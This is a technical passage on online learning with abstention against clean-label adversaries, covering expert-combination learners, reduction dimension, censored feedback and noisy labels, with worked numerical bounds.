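Each check determines whether some function in the class fits a given set of labels. A single check may be easy, as it is for half-spaces, but the number of checks is a problem. Blanchard and colleagues suggest looking for a learner that is efficient given an oracle for empirical risk minimization, a routine that returns the function in the class with the fewest errors on a labelled data set. One call to the oracle performs one check, so an efficient learner would have to make only a modest number of calls per round.

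The learner can save some computation by building its list of unsettled sets from small sets upwards. Every subset of an unsettled set is itself unsettled, so the learner never has to extend a settled set. On thresholds the list has at most three entries, including the empty set, but on other classes it can still be enormous. If a class consists of ten separate copies of the single-point class and the learner has seen 1,000 different points in each, all with label 0, there are about 10³⁰ unsettled sets. Here the learner can calculate the potential quickly because it is the product of ten separate potentials, but a general class has no such shortcut.

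The learner also does not need the exact potential, because its decision depends only on whether P₀ and P₁ are above three quarters of Θ(S). Suppose the learner could draw an unsettled set U at random, with probability proportional to β^|U|. The ratio P₀/Θ(S) is the probability that U stays unsettled when the new example has label 0, plus β times the probability that U and the new example are unsettled together. A moderate number of random sets would therefore give a good estimate of the ratio, and small errors in the estimate would change only the constants in the bounds. The hard part is drawing such sets without first listing them all, which may well be possible for some classes and not others.

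## Adversaries that react to the learner

The guarantee for the learner that adds up unsettled sets holds only against oblivious adversaries, because its proof reorders the clean examples while keeping the injected ones fixed.

This step fails against the adaptive adversary that copies each clean draw. For example, in the class of functions that are 1 at exactly one point, suppose the first two clean draws are 0.3 and 0.8, both with label 0. If 0.3 comes first, the first three rounds are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, and the learner abstains on 0.8.

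The learner abstains on the last example with probability 1, but the reordering argument gives 1/2 because it keeps the injected 0.3 in the middle when it swaps the two clean examples. The swap produces the stream 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, in which the learner answers the last example correctly because the injected copy has revealed its label. Only the original order then ends in an abstention, which is where the 1/2 comes from. The swapped stream never occurs, because when 0.8 comes first, the adversary injects 0.8. The stream is then 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, and the learner abstains on the last example, as it does in the original order.

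### Guessing which rounds were clean

Even an adaptive adversary cannot change the clean draws. If the learner had a set of past examples known to be clean, that set would be a fair sample from the distribution μ, and every later clean example would be a fresh draw from μ. Blanchard and colleagues call such a set a clean bank.

The learner is not told which rounds were clean, so Yu and Blanchard have it run many simulated learners, called experts, one for each possible set of clean rounds. It then combines the experts' answers so that it does nearly as well as the expert with the correct set, even though it never identifies that expert.

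There are about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ experts, one for each way to choose 100 rounds out of 10,000. That is too many for the method to be practical, but the error bounds depend only on the logarithm of this number, which is about 557.

### What a single expert does

Yu and Blanchard call their experts weak learners. Each one is defined by a set of rounds and a guess at the labels on those rounds. It answers with the guessed labels on the rounds in its set and abstains on all others until the set is complete. If the set consists of the first clean rounds and the guessed labels are correct, the expert makes no errors in this period, because it abstains only on injected rounds.

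From then on, the expert behaves much like the 2023 learner for a known distribution, which uses the shattering probabilities ρₖ(V). The expert estimates these from its bank, which it divides into m blocks of N examples. It computes the fraction of each block's k-element subsets that the version space V shatters, then takes the median of the m fractions because a few unrepresentative blocks cannot change the median much.

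The 2023 learner had to recognize shattering probabilities as small as T^(−d), and no bank of fewer than T examples would seem large enough for that. Yu and Blanchard avoid the problem by choosing the level k again on every round. The expert uses the highest k for which each of the estimated ratios

ρ₁/ρ₀, ρ₂/ρ₁, …, ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁

is above a chosen precision ε. The random error in the estimate of ρₖ depends on the shattering probabilities at lower levels. If none of the ratios is below ε, a block of order d²/ε examples gives each ρₖ to within 20 per cent, even when ρₖ itself is as small as ε^k.

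In the earlier example of an interval whose ends lie in gaps of widths u and v, the ratio ρ₂/ρ₁ is 2uv/(u + v). With ε = 0.01 and v = 0.1, the expert moves from level 2 to level 1 once u falls below about 0.005. With T = 10,000, the 2023 learner stays at level 2 until u falls to 0.00000005.

The expert abstains if both labels would keep at least 0.9 of the estimated ρₖ, and otherwise predicts the label that keeps more. Since the estimates may be off by up to 20 per cent either way, keeping 0.9 of the estimate guarantees keeping at least 0.9 × 0.8/1.2 = 0.6 of the true value, which is the threshold in the 2023 proof. Once the estimate of ρ₁ is at most ε, the expert predicts only when the label is certain.

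An expert with the right guess makes on the order of d² log(1/ε) mistakes and, in expectation, abstains on at most 18εT clean examples. The constants are large. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and 100 million rounds, the proof requires a bank of 37 million clean examples.

### Combining experts that may abstain

Almost all the experts have guessed wrong. The learner can discard an expert after M mistakes, the number a correct expert might make, but this is not enough. If a different expert answers on each round, and each answers only once and is wrong, a learner that followed them would be wrong on every round even though no expert had made more than one mistake.

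Yu and Blanchard's procedure, AbstainBoost, ignores the first s answers of every expert, so experts that answer only a few times have no influence. An expert that answers far more than M times before the learner discards it must be right most of the time, so a majority of such experts is usually right. The expert with the right guess loses only s answers.

A majority vote is reliable only when a reasonable share of the experts that could vote do so. AbstainBoost therefore sorts rounds into about log₂ L layers, where L is the total number of experts. The top layer handles rounds on which more than half of the experts answer, the next layer handles rounds on which between a quarter and a half answer, and so on. Each layer ignores up to s answers from each expert. If too few answers remain, the round passes to a lower layer, and the learner abstains only when no answers are left. The best value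 of s is unknown, so each layer tries every value from 0 to s_max and takes a weighted vote among the results.

Compared with any expert that makes fewer than M mistakes, the learner has at most s_max ⌈log L⌉ additional clean abstentions. Its number of mistakes is at most a constant times

(M + log T) × T log L / s_max.

This holds for any collection of experts, even if an adaptive adversary chooses their answers.

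### The first bound for every VC class

A smaller ε makes the correct expert abstain less often, but it requires a larger bank and therefore more experts. Ignoring d and logarithmic factors, log L is of order 1/ε. With ε = T^(−α) and s_max = T^(1−2α), the correct expert abstains on about T^(1−α) clean examples, and the learner adds s_max log L abstentions, which is also about T^(1−α). The number of mistakes is about T × T^α / T^(1−2α) = T^(3α).

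With the omitted factors, the result for any α between 0 and 1/3 is

O(T^(3α)) mistakes and O(d² T^(1−α) log^(5/3) T) expected clean abstentions.

At α = 1/4, the numbers of mistakes and abstentions are both of order T^(3/4), up to the factor d² and logarithms. This was the first sublinear guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension with an unknown clean distribution. There was still a large gap between it and the lower bound, which allows T^α mistakes for the same number of abstentions. The history potential later closed that gap for oblivious adversaries without experts.

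The guarantee for AbstainBoost on general classes also requires an oblivious adversary, but for a different reason than in the three-round example. The estimates that the correct expert makes from its bank depend on this assumption, while combining the experts works against any adversary.

### An attack on the clean bank

A clean bank is a fair sample, but an adaptive adversary has seen it and can choose its injections based on it. In the earlier example of functions that are 1 at exactly one point, suppose the clean distribution is uniform and every label in the bank is 0. Once the bank is complete, the adversary injects a copy of every example in it.

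Suppose the expert updates its version space after every label. Once it has received the copies, the version space contains only functions whose single 1 lies outside the bank. No example in the bank then has an open label, so the estimate of ρ₁ is 0. The true value is still 1, because a fresh clean draw almost surely lands on a new point. Since the estimate implies that hardly any clean examples have open labels, the expert switches to predicting only when certain and abstains on every clean example from then on.

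An oblivious adversary cannot do this because it does not know which points are in the bank. The version spaces that the expert reaches are then independent of the bank. Each round involves at most three version spaces, the current one and its two possible restrictions, so it is enough to show that the estimates are accurate for all 3T of them.

Against adaptive adversaries, Yu and Blanchard have the expert update its version space only when it makes a mistake. This defeats the copying attack because the expert correctly answers 0 on each copy, so its version space never changes. In general, the expert makes few mistakes, so its version space depends on only a few labelled points. The adversary can still choose these points after seeing the bank, so the estimates must be accurate for every version space that a few labelled points could produce.

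### Reduction dimension

There are usually infinitely many such version spaces, but the estimates depend only on which labellings a version space allows for the examples in the bank, so many version spaces give the same estimates. If the number of distinct sets of labellings is not too large, a moderately sized bank can be reliable for all the version spaces at once.

Fix n points and a limit l on the number of labelled examples. For each choice of at most l labelled examples, the functions in the class that agree with them produce a set of labellings of the n points. The l-reduction dimension measures how quickly the number of different sets grows with n. It is the smallest whole number D such that, for every n ≥ D and every choice of n points, at most n^D different sets arise.

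Thresholds are a simple case. On n ordered points, a threshold has n + 1 possible boundary positions, and labelled examples narrow these to an unbroken run. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 such runs, plus one more possibility if the labels contradict each other. For n = 3 this gives 11, which is more than 3² but less than 3³. For every larger n the number is also below n³, so the reduction dimension of thresholds is 3 for any l of at least 2. On 1,000 points there are 1,001 labellings, which can form more than 10³⁰⁰ sets, but labelled examples can leave only 501,502 of those sets.

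The dimension usually grows with l. In the class of functions that are 1 at exactly one point, an adversary can rule out any l of the n points by showing them with label 0, and each choice leaves a different set of labellings. The number of choices grows like n^l, so the dimension is at least l. Yu and Blanchard show that for a class of VC dimension 1, this dimension is at most l plus a constant.

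They give the value 4p + 1 for axis-aligned rectangles in p dimensions, for every l, which is too low. Even for intervals, where p = 1, an adversary can rule out any l of the n points, so the dimension is again at least l. In p dimensions it is still finite and at most of order pl, because the possible labellings depend only on the order of the labelled points and the bank examples along each axis.

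This is roughly why a finite reduction dimension makes the expert's estimates reliable. For one fixed version space, the chance that the median of m blocks is far off falls exponentially with m. If there are n^D cases to cover, using on the order of D log n blocks keeps the chance of an error in even one of them small. The adversary can choose any case, but it is unlikely to find one in which the bank is misleading.

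### Linear classifiers in any dimension

For linear classifiers in p dimensions, Yu and Blanchard show that the l-reduction dimension is at most of order p²l. In the plane, the labellings that half-planes can give to a set of points depend only on the orientation of each triple, meaning whether the path from the first point through the second to the third turns left, turns right or goes straight. This orientation is the sign of a polynomial in the points' coordinates. In p dimensions, the labellings depend in the same way on the orientations of groups of p + 1 points. A theorem that Warren proved in 1968 bounds the number of sign patterns these polynomials can form as an adversary moves its l labelled points.

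The expert may make a number of mistakes of order d² log T, and d is p + 1, so the relevant reduction dimension is of order p⁴ log T. AbstainBoost then has the following guarantee against adaptive adversaries, up to logarithmic factors:

T^(3α) mistakes and p^4.67 T^(1−α) expected clean abstentions.

At α = 1/4, the combined error grows like T^(3/4) in every dimension.

AbstainBoost also handles adaptive adversaries for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. The specialized learners from 2023 already did this, with a combined error of order √(T log T), which is much smaller than AbstainBoost's.

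### Normalized scores

Blanchard and colleagues kept the plan of guessing a clean bank and improved each of its parts. Their expert replaces the level-by-level rule with the weighted potential, which combines all the shattering probabilities. For a block S of the bank, Θ^S(V) is this potential with β = T and with the fractions of shattered subsets in S in place of the true probabilities. The score of label b for a new example x is

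a_b = the average over all blocks S of Θ^S(V_b) / Θ^S(V),

where V_b contains the functions in V that give x the label b. Each block is normalized separately, so a block with an unusually large potential does not dominate the average. The expert abstains if both scores are above 3/4 and otherwise predicts the label with the higher score.

For example, suppose a threshold's boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.7, T is 10,000, and 500 of the 1,000 examples in a block fall in this gap. The potential is 1 + 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,001. If 400 of the 500 are above 0.3, a label of 0 at 0.3 would reduce the potential to 4,001, and a label of 1 would reduce it to 1,001. The block's ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, so if the other blocks are similar, the expert predicts 0.

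Each wrong prediction reduces the geometric mean of the block potentials to less than 15/16 of its previous value. The potentials start at (1 + T)^d or less and never fall below 1, so the expert makes at most about 15.5 d ln T mistakes. This bound is linear in d, while the older expert's is quadratic.

The bound on clean abstentions again uses reordering, but only among clean examples. When a version space is fixed without looking at a block of N bank examples or a new clean draw, these N + 1 examples are exchangeable. If each in turn is treated as the new one, at most d + 4(N + 1)/T of them can leave both labels with a large share of the block's potential. The actual new draw therefore does so with probability about d/N. The argument involves no injected examples, so it holds however the adversary chose them. The reduction dimension extends the result from one fixed version space to all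 those the expert may reach.

### Short lists of witnesses

In AbstainBoost, an expert has to specify every round in its bank. Blanchard and colleagues found a much shorter description. If we pick a block at random, and then pick one of its shattered subsets with probability proportional to the subset's contribution to the potential, the score a_b is exactly the probability that V_b still shatters that subset. A modest random sample of these subsets, called witnesses, therefore gives a good estimate of the score.

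In the threshold example, nearly every witness is a single point in the gap from 0.2 to 0.7. If the expert keeps 20 of them, about 16 will be above 0.3, which gives label 0 a score of about 0.8, as the whole block does. The proof needs scores accurate to within 1/64 for every possible x at once, so the lists have to be longer than this, but their length is only of order D log(dD) and does not depend on the size of the bank.

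The distribution of the witnesses depends on the version space, so the expert needs a new list after each of its mistakes. An expert is now defined by a starting round and one list for each possible number of past mistakes. The learner runs an expert for every possible choice of lists, and one of these has exactly the lists that a true clean bank would provide. The bank appears only in the proof, so it can be made much larger to improve the estimates without increasing log L.

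### Weighted votes

The third change replaces the layers of AbstainBoost with a single weighted vote. All experts start with the same weight. If the experts predicting 0 and those predicting 1 each hold less than a fraction κ of the total weight, the learner abstains and then multiplies the weight of every expert that predicted a label by 1 + γ, where γ is small. Otherwise, it predicts the label with more weight behind it and halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

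If the learner makes a mistake, experts with at least a fraction κ of the weight were wrong too, so the total weight drops by at least a fraction κ/2. If the learner abstains, the experts that gain weight hold less than a fraction 2κ of the total, so the total rises only slightly. A good expert gains weight each time it predicts while the learner abstains. This cannot continue for long, because the expert's weight would exceed the total.

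Suppose some expert makes at most M mistakes, and let R = 1 + ln L + M ln 2. With γ = R/(2κT), the learner makes at most 4R/κ mistakes. On any set of rounds, including the clean ones, it abstains at most 8κT more times than that expert. With 10¹⁰⁰ experts, M = 100, κ = 0.001 and 100 million rounds, the limits are about 1.2 million mistakes and 800,000 extra abstentions. For the same number of extra abstentions, AbstainBoost's mistake bound grows with the square of log L, while the new bound grows linearly with log L.

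The new expert does not guess the labels of the examples in its bank, so it abstains until the bank is full, and every clean example in the bank counts against it. Blanchard and colleagues reduce these abstentions by repeatedly doubling the size of the bank. While the expert collects a larger bank, it uses the smaller one it already has. Each phase has twice as many clean rounds as the last but half the chance of abstaining on each one, so every phase adds about the same number of clean abstentions. There are at most about log₂ T phases.

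### The resulting trade-off

Let D be the reduction dimension for about 15.5 d ln T labelled examples, which is as many as the expert may need. For any ε between 0 and 1, the learner of Blanchard and colleagues makes at most

C d² D log⁴(2T) / ε mistakes and εT + C d D log²(2T) expected clean abstentions,

where C is a constant. The bounds hold against adaptive adversaries, even under censored feedback. In terms of α, the learner makes about T^α mistakes and T^(1−α) clean abstentions, apart from factors of d, D and log T.

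No learner can improve on these powers of T for every class with finite reduction dimension. The earlier lower bound holds for one such class, the paths in a tree, which has VC dimension 1 and therefore finite reduction dimension.

For linear classifiers, D is of order p³ log T, and the bounds become

O(T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T) mistakes and O(p⁵ T^(1−α) log⁵ T) expected clean abstentions.

The logarithms greatly increase the abstention bound. In the plane, where p⁵ = 32, with α = 1/2 and all hidden constants set to 1, the bound is 32 (ln T)⁵ √T. At a million rounds this is about 16 billion, which is uninformative because the learner can abstain at most a million times. The bound does not fall below T until T reaches about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

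Choosing ε directly gives a much better result. Still without constants, the mistakes are at most 32 (ln T)⁵/ε, and the clean abstentions are at most about εT. The best ε makes these equal, for a total of

2 √(32 T (ln T)⁵).

This bound falls below T at about 400 million rounds, and at a trillion rounds it is about 4.5 per cent of T. The real threshold is much higher, because the hidden constants include a factor of 32 from the weighted vote and a factor of about 15 from the expert's own mistakes. The certificate method's bound for half-planes, with its constants included, becomes useful after about a million rounds. In the plane, the older learner therefore has the better guarantee except in extremely long games.

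The table compares the three guarantees for linear classifiers against adaptive adversaries, without constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Dimensions covered | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and Goel, certificates | 2 | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard, AbstainBoost | any p | p^4.67 T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues, witness lists | any p | p^2.5 T^(1/2) |

### Classes without finite reduction dimension

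Nobody knows whether a learner can achieve sublinear error against adaptive adversaries on every class of finite VC dimension when the clean distribution is unknown. Yu and Blanchard posed this question, and Blanchard and colleagues left it open. Known methods cover classes with a finite reduction dimension and classes with suitable witnesses or certificates.

Yu and Blanchard know of no natural class with finite VC dimension and infinite reduction dimension, but an artificial one is easy to construct. Let the domain consist of infinitely many people and all the committees they could form. For each committee and each of its members, the class contains the function that is 1 on that member and that committee and 0 elsewhere. Each function has only two 1s, so the VC dimension is 2. But if a committee is labelled 1, the person labelled 1 must be one of its members. Given n people, the committee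 could include any subset of them, so varying the committee in a single labelled example changes which labellings of those people are possible. The number of different sets of possible labellings is 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any power of n.

This class is nevertheless easy to learn. A learner that remembers the labels it has seen and predicts 0 on every new example makes at most two mistakes in the whole game. A finite reduction dimension is therefore sufficient for the method but not necessary for learning. The open question concerns classes with an infinite reduction dimension and no such simple learner.

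Yu and Blanchard expect finite VC dimension to be enough. They say a proof along their lines would need to show that a learner given in advance a clean sample of size T^α, for some α < 1, can handle an adaptive adversary with few mistakes on every class of finite VC dimension. Combining experts would then remove the need for the advance sample. The obstacle is that the adversary can tailor its examples to a sample it has seen, as in the copying attack. The known lower bounds do not settle the matter, since they use only oblivious adversaries.

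Both papers on banks of clean examples also assume that the adversary fixes the target before the game. The 2023 learner for a known clean distribution does not need this assumption. The newer proof appears to work without it as long as the labels are consistent with some function in the class, because the proof covers every version space the expert could reach, but Blanchard and colleagues do not claim this stronger result.

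## Hidden labels and wrong labels

Most of the learners so far see a correct label after every round. Hiding the labels of abstained rounds hardly changes the worst-case bounds, although it makes thresholds much harder to learn. Wrong labels are more harmful, because a single one can remove the target from the version space.

A learner that knows the clean distribution can achieve the same bounds under censored feedback as under full feedback. The weighted-potential learner needs to update its version space only after its own mistakes, and it always receives the labels for those rounds. Blanchard and colleagues state its guarantee for full feedback, but their proof never uses the label of a round on which the learner abstained, so the guarantee also holds when those labels are hidden.

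### What hidden labels cost on thresholds

When the clean distribution is unknown, thresholds are no longer an easy class under censored feedback. With full feedback, the disagreement-based learner abstains on about 18 clean examples in 10,000 rounds, but with censored feedback it never receives a label that would narrow its version space. Other learners can do better by guessing, though a short calculation not in the published papers shows that none can get close to 18.

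The adversary divides the stream into 140 rows of 70 rounds and repeats a single point in each row. The first point is 0.5, and each later point is the midpoint of the interval in which the boundary could still lie, given the correct labels of the earlier points. Before the game, the adversary sets each point's label by a coin toss, which fixes the target. It also picks one row at random to be clean and injects all the others. The clean distribution always produces the clean row's point.

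If the learner abstains throughout a row, there is a 1 in 140 chance that all 70 abstentions count, so the expected error is 1/2. If it guesses, its first guess is wrong with probability 1/2. Each row therefore adds at least 1/2 to the expected error, for a total of at least 70 over the whole game. For general T, the same construction forces an error of about √(T/2). With full feedback, a learner could abstain once per row, see the label and answer correctly for the rest of the row, for a total expected error of 1.

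### Keeping examples without their labels

The learner that adds up unsettled sets uses the label of every past example. If it kept only the examples whose labels it had seen under censored feedback, it would abstain on every round. When the history is empty, either label for a new example gives a potential of 1 + β, so the learner abstains. Abstaining keeps the label hidden, so the history is still empty on the next round.

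The proof would still fail if the learner were given a few labels at the start. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the history would contain only examples on which the learner had chosen to predict. Swapping two clean examples could change those choices, so the exchangeability argument would no longer apply.

In their solution, the learner keeps every example without its label and uses labels only after mistakes, to remove functions from the version space V. The potential is now a sum over all sets of past examples that V shatters, and each set contributes the product of its members' weights. The weights start at β and grow with age, as before. The rule for predicting and abstaining stays the same.

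On thresholds, the simpler full-feedback learner, whose weights do not grow with age, abstains whenever a label is open. The censored learner must sometimes guess, because otherwise it would never narrow the gap around the boundary. If the past examples in the gap have total weight s, the potential is 1 + s, and the learner guesses whenever s is at least 1. With β = 0.01, a hundred past examples in the gap are always enough to make it guess.

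For functions that are 1 at exactly one point, the new potential also defeats the adaptive adversary that copies every clean draw, because copies with open labels now add to the potential. With β = 0.01, the censored learner abstains for 29 rounds and then predicts 0 on every new point. However, the learner's general guarantee still covers only oblivious adversaries.

### Restarting the version space

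The version space depends on which mistakes the learner has made, and these depend on the order of the clean examples. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove their abstention bound for every version space that up to m mistakes could produce, of which there are about T^m. Covering them all adds a term of order (m log T)/i to the probability of abstaining on the i-th clean example, which sums to order m log² T over the whole game.

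Over the whole game, m could be of order βT. To keep m small, the learner resets V to the full class every d ln(T + 1)/β rounds, rounded up, but keeps its unlabelled examples. Between resets, it makes at most on the order of d log T mistakes. Substituting this bound for m gives the additional d log³ T clean abstentions in their theorem.

With d = 1, β = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the learner restarts every 922 rounds, which divides the game into 11 periods. At each restart it forgets what it learned from its mistakes. On the single-point class, an adversary can therefore present the special point once in each period and cause up to 11 mistakes, whereas a learner with a permanent memory would make one.

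A reset can also raise the potential, by a factor of at most (T + 1)^(2d). The resets are far enough apart that together they allow no more growth than the ordinary rounds do. The learner therefore makes at most

4βT / ln(4/3) ≈ 13.9βT

mistakes, about twice the bound for full feedback. The expected number of clean abstentions is at most a constant times

d/β + d log³(2T).

If β = √(d/T), both counts are of order √(dT) once T is large enough. For d = 1, ignoring constants, this takes about 35 million rounds, because log³(2T) is larger than √T until then.

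The proof also requires the clean examples to be independent. With full feedback, a fixed collection of clean examples in random order was enough, but Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether this is enough with censored feedback. They report using the AI models GPT 5.6 Pro and GPT 6 Astra to improve parts of the censored-feedback proof and verifying the result themselves.

### Experts with guessed labels

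Against adaptive adversaries, the learner combines many experts, each of which changes its version space after its own mistakes. Under censored feedback, the label stays hidden when the learner abstains. If an expert made a prediction on that round, the learner cannot determine whether the expert was wrong.

Yu and Blanchard avoid this by giving each expert a list of rounds with a guessed label for each. The expert updates its version space on exactly those rounds using the guessed labels, so it doesn't need the real ones. The learner runs an expert for every possible list. One of these lists contains exactly the rounds on which a good expert would have made a mistake, each with its correct label.

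Blanchard and colleagues use the same method with shorter expert descriptions. These descriptions already list witnesses for each possible mistake, so adding a round number and a label makes little difference. The weighted vote also works without the hidden labels, because after an abstention it rewards every expert that predicted, right or wrong. The bounds are therefore the same as with full feedback, up to constants.

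The earlier algorithm of Yu and Blanchard, called C-AbstainBoost, discards experts after a certain number of mistakes. It counts only the mistakes it can see, which is enough because an expert's other mistakes occur on rounds when the combined learner abstains. Against adaptive adversaries, the guarantee matches the one for full feedback. Against oblivious adversaries, T^(3α) mistakes now come with clean abstentions of order

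d^(10/3) log^(7/3) T × T^(1−α),

where the factor before T^(1−α) was previously d² log^(5/3) T.

The oblivious case gets worse because the full-feedback expert updates after every label, and guessing all those labels would require far too many experts. The censored expert updates only after mistakes, but when it makes them depends on its bank of clean examples. Its estimates must therefore be reliable for many more version spaces, which requires a larger bank. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and 100 million rounds, the required bank grows from 37 million examples to about 1.4 billion, which exceeds the number of rounds.

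The table compares Blanchard and colleagues' bounds under the two kinds of feedback, omitting constants. Each cell gives the mistakes first, then the expected clean abstentions.

| Clean distribution | Adversary | Full feedback | Censored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | adaptive | d log T; 2 | the same |
| Unknown | oblivious | βT; d/β + d log(1 + βT/d) | βT; d/β + d log³ T |
| Unknown, with finite reduction dimension D | adaptive | d²D log⁴ T/ε; εT + dD log² T | the same |

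### Random errors in the labels

In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) studied a version of the game with random labels. The adversary still chooses only the point, and the label comes from the correct distribution for that point. An injected example is therefore no more likely to have a wrong label than a clean example at the same point.

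Random classification noise, the simplest model, flips each label with the same probability η < 1/2. Under Massart noise, this probability can vary between points but must stay below a fixed limit that is less than 1/2. Tsybakov noise allows it to come arbitrarily close to 1/2, provided that few clean examples fall where the probability is close to 1/2. The agnostic model, the most general, makes no assumption about the noise and compares the learner with the best function in the class.

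The learner in the thesis knows the clean distribution. The adversary may not inject examples from regions where that distribution has zero probability, because the model does not define the labels there. This rules out some attacks that the noise-free game allows.

Heinzler counts mistakes relative to the target by subtracting the errors that the target would make on the noisy labels. With η = 0.1, a prediction that contradicts the target adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the score on average, and a prediction that agrees with it adds nothing. But the formula as written also subtracts the target's errors on rounds when the learner abstains, so a learner that abstained on 10,000 injected examples would score about −1,000. Comparing the learner with the target only on rounds when the learner predicts avoids this.

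For thresholds with random classification noise, Heinzler adapts the disagreement-based learner and proves bounds on both expected errors. The main difficulty is deciding when to update, since no single label can be trusted. (The thesis also reworks several proofs from 2023. For rectangles in p dimensions, it obtains an error of order p√(T log T), which agrees with the corrected count given earlier.)

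### A single flipped label

Suppose the boundary is at 0.6 and the learner has seen 0.21 with label 0 and 0.83 with label 1. The next example is 0.3, and nature flips its label to 1. The version space shrinks to the thresholds with 0.21 < a ≤ 0.3, which exclude the target. The noise-free learner now treats every point from 0.3 upwards as certain to have label 1.

When 0.45 arrives, the learner predicts 1 and sees the correct label, 0. No threshold fits all four labels, so the version space is empty and the learner has no basis for further predictions. It could ignore labels that contradict its predictions, but then it would answer wrongly on every example between 0.3 and 0.6. With a uniform clean distribution, it would make about 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 clean rounds. An adversary could inject 0.45 on every round and make nearly all the answers wrong.

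The noise-free proofs fail because they assume the target never leaves the version space. Without this assumption, a label on which all remaining functions agree can be wrong. The potential-based learners have the same problem, because their mistake bounds require the potential to stay at 1 or above, and an empty version space has a potential of 0. Injected examples can now also do lasting harm, because they may leave the learner certain of a wrong label.

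The adversary does not control the noise, but it can create more opportunities for a harmful error. With η = 0.1, it could inject 0.211, 0.212, 0.213 and so on. The learner abstains on these points without penalty until the noise flips a label, and then it loses the target. The chance that no label is flipped in 100 injections, which take the points up to 0.31, is less than 1 in 30,000.

### Requiring more evidence

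For thresholds, simple changes to the rule make the learner more robust. The rules and calculations below are illustrations and do not come from the thesis.

First suppose the learner knows that at most r labels will be wrong, although an adversary may choose which ones. The learner can keep every threshold that contradicts at most r labels and predict only when all of these agree, so its predictions never contradict the target. It can abstain on a clean example only if at most 2r earlier clean examples lie between that example and the boundary. Among any n clean examples, at most 4r + 2 could therefore cause an abstention if they came last. By exchangeability, the bound on expected clean abstentions over 10,000 rounds rises from 18.6 to about 50 when allowing for one wrong label, and to about 271 when allowing for ten.

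This rule is too cautious for random noise. With η = 0.1, about 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and r = 1,000 gives a bound of about 7,700 clean abstentions. The learner can do better by looking for evidence near the new example x. It predicts 0 if earlier 0s outnumber earlier 1s by at least 13 in some interval extending right from x, and it predicts 1 if earlier 1s outnumber earlier 0s by at least 13 in some interval extending left from x. If neither or both conditions hold, it abstains.

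The learner can contradict the target only if some interval on one side of the boundary has 13 more wrong labels than correct ones. The probability of this is at most (1/9)¹³ for any one interval. An oblivious adversary's examples do not depend on the noise, so we can add this bound over the relevant intervals, of which there are at most 50 million. The chance that the learner contradicts the target in 10,000 rounds is therefore at most about 1 in 50,000.

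The learner also rarely abstains on a clean example once 40 earlier clean examples lie between it and the boundary. Among any n clean examples, at most 80 have fewer than 40 others between them and the boundary, so the expected number of clean abstentions is at most about 470. This bound is much larger than 18.6, but for a fixed η it still grows only like log² T.

An adaptive adversary that sees the noisy labels can defeat this rule. It injects points just below 0.6, always between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest one labelled 1. Whichever label each point receives, the 0s all stay to the left of the 1s, and the learner abstains. After 8,900 injections, about 890 points wrongly labelled 1 form a single block just below the boundary. The adversary then presents points between this block and 0.6, in increasing order. The learner wrongly predicts 1 on nearly 1,100 of them before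 the correct 0s outweigh the block.

An adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one on thresholds without noise, but it has a large advantage when some labels are wrong, because it can see which ones were wrong before choosing where to place the next example.

### Wrong labels on every injected round

If the adversary can choose the labels on all injected rounds, no learner can succeed, even if it knows the clean distribution. For example, suppose the target is a threshold chosen at random from 0.4 and 0.6, and each round is clean with probability 1/2. On injected rounds, the adversary draws an example from the same uniform distribution as on clean rounds but labels it using the other threshold.

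The stream looks the same whichever threshold is the target. About 2,000 of 10,000 examples fall between 0.4 and 0.6. On each of these, a prediction contradicts the target with probability 1/2, and an abstention falls on a clean round with probability 1/2, so the learner's expected error is at least 1,000 and grows in proportion to T.

### More than two labels and numerical predictions

The general theorems for this game cover only two labels, but with full feedback a simple reduction extends them to any finite number of labels. The learner writes each label in binary, which takes two digits for three labels. It runs a separate two-label learner for each digit and answers only if all of them do.

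The combined learner gives a wrong answer only if one of the two learners is wrong, and it abstains only if one of them abstains. Its mistakes are therefore at most the sum of the two learners' mistakes, and the same holds for abstentions. If the classes for the two digits have VC dimensions d₁ and d₂ and the combined learner knows the clean distribution, it makes at most about 3.5(d₁ + d₂) ln T mistakes and four expected clean abstentions. For k labels, the method needs log₂ k learners, rounded up, so it does not work with infinitely many labels.

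A learner that predicts numbers needs a tolerance, because it can rarely predict a value exactly. Suppose the target is a non-decreasing function with values between 0 and 1, such as a drug dose that rises with body weight, and a prediction counts as a mistake if it is off by more than 0.05. The value at a new example must lie between the values at the nearest earlier examples on each side. If those two values are at most 0.1 apart, the learner predicts their midpoint, which is off by at most 0.05. Otherwise, it abstains.

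This learner makes no mistakes as long as the values it sees are correct. Fewer than 20 of any n clean examples can have neighbours whose values differ by more than 0.1, because the target rises by at most 1 in total and each part of that rise counts towards at most two examples. Injected examples can only narrow the limits. By the exchangeability argument, the learner is therefore expected to abstain on at most about 144 clean examples in 10,000 rounds, even against an adaptive adversary.
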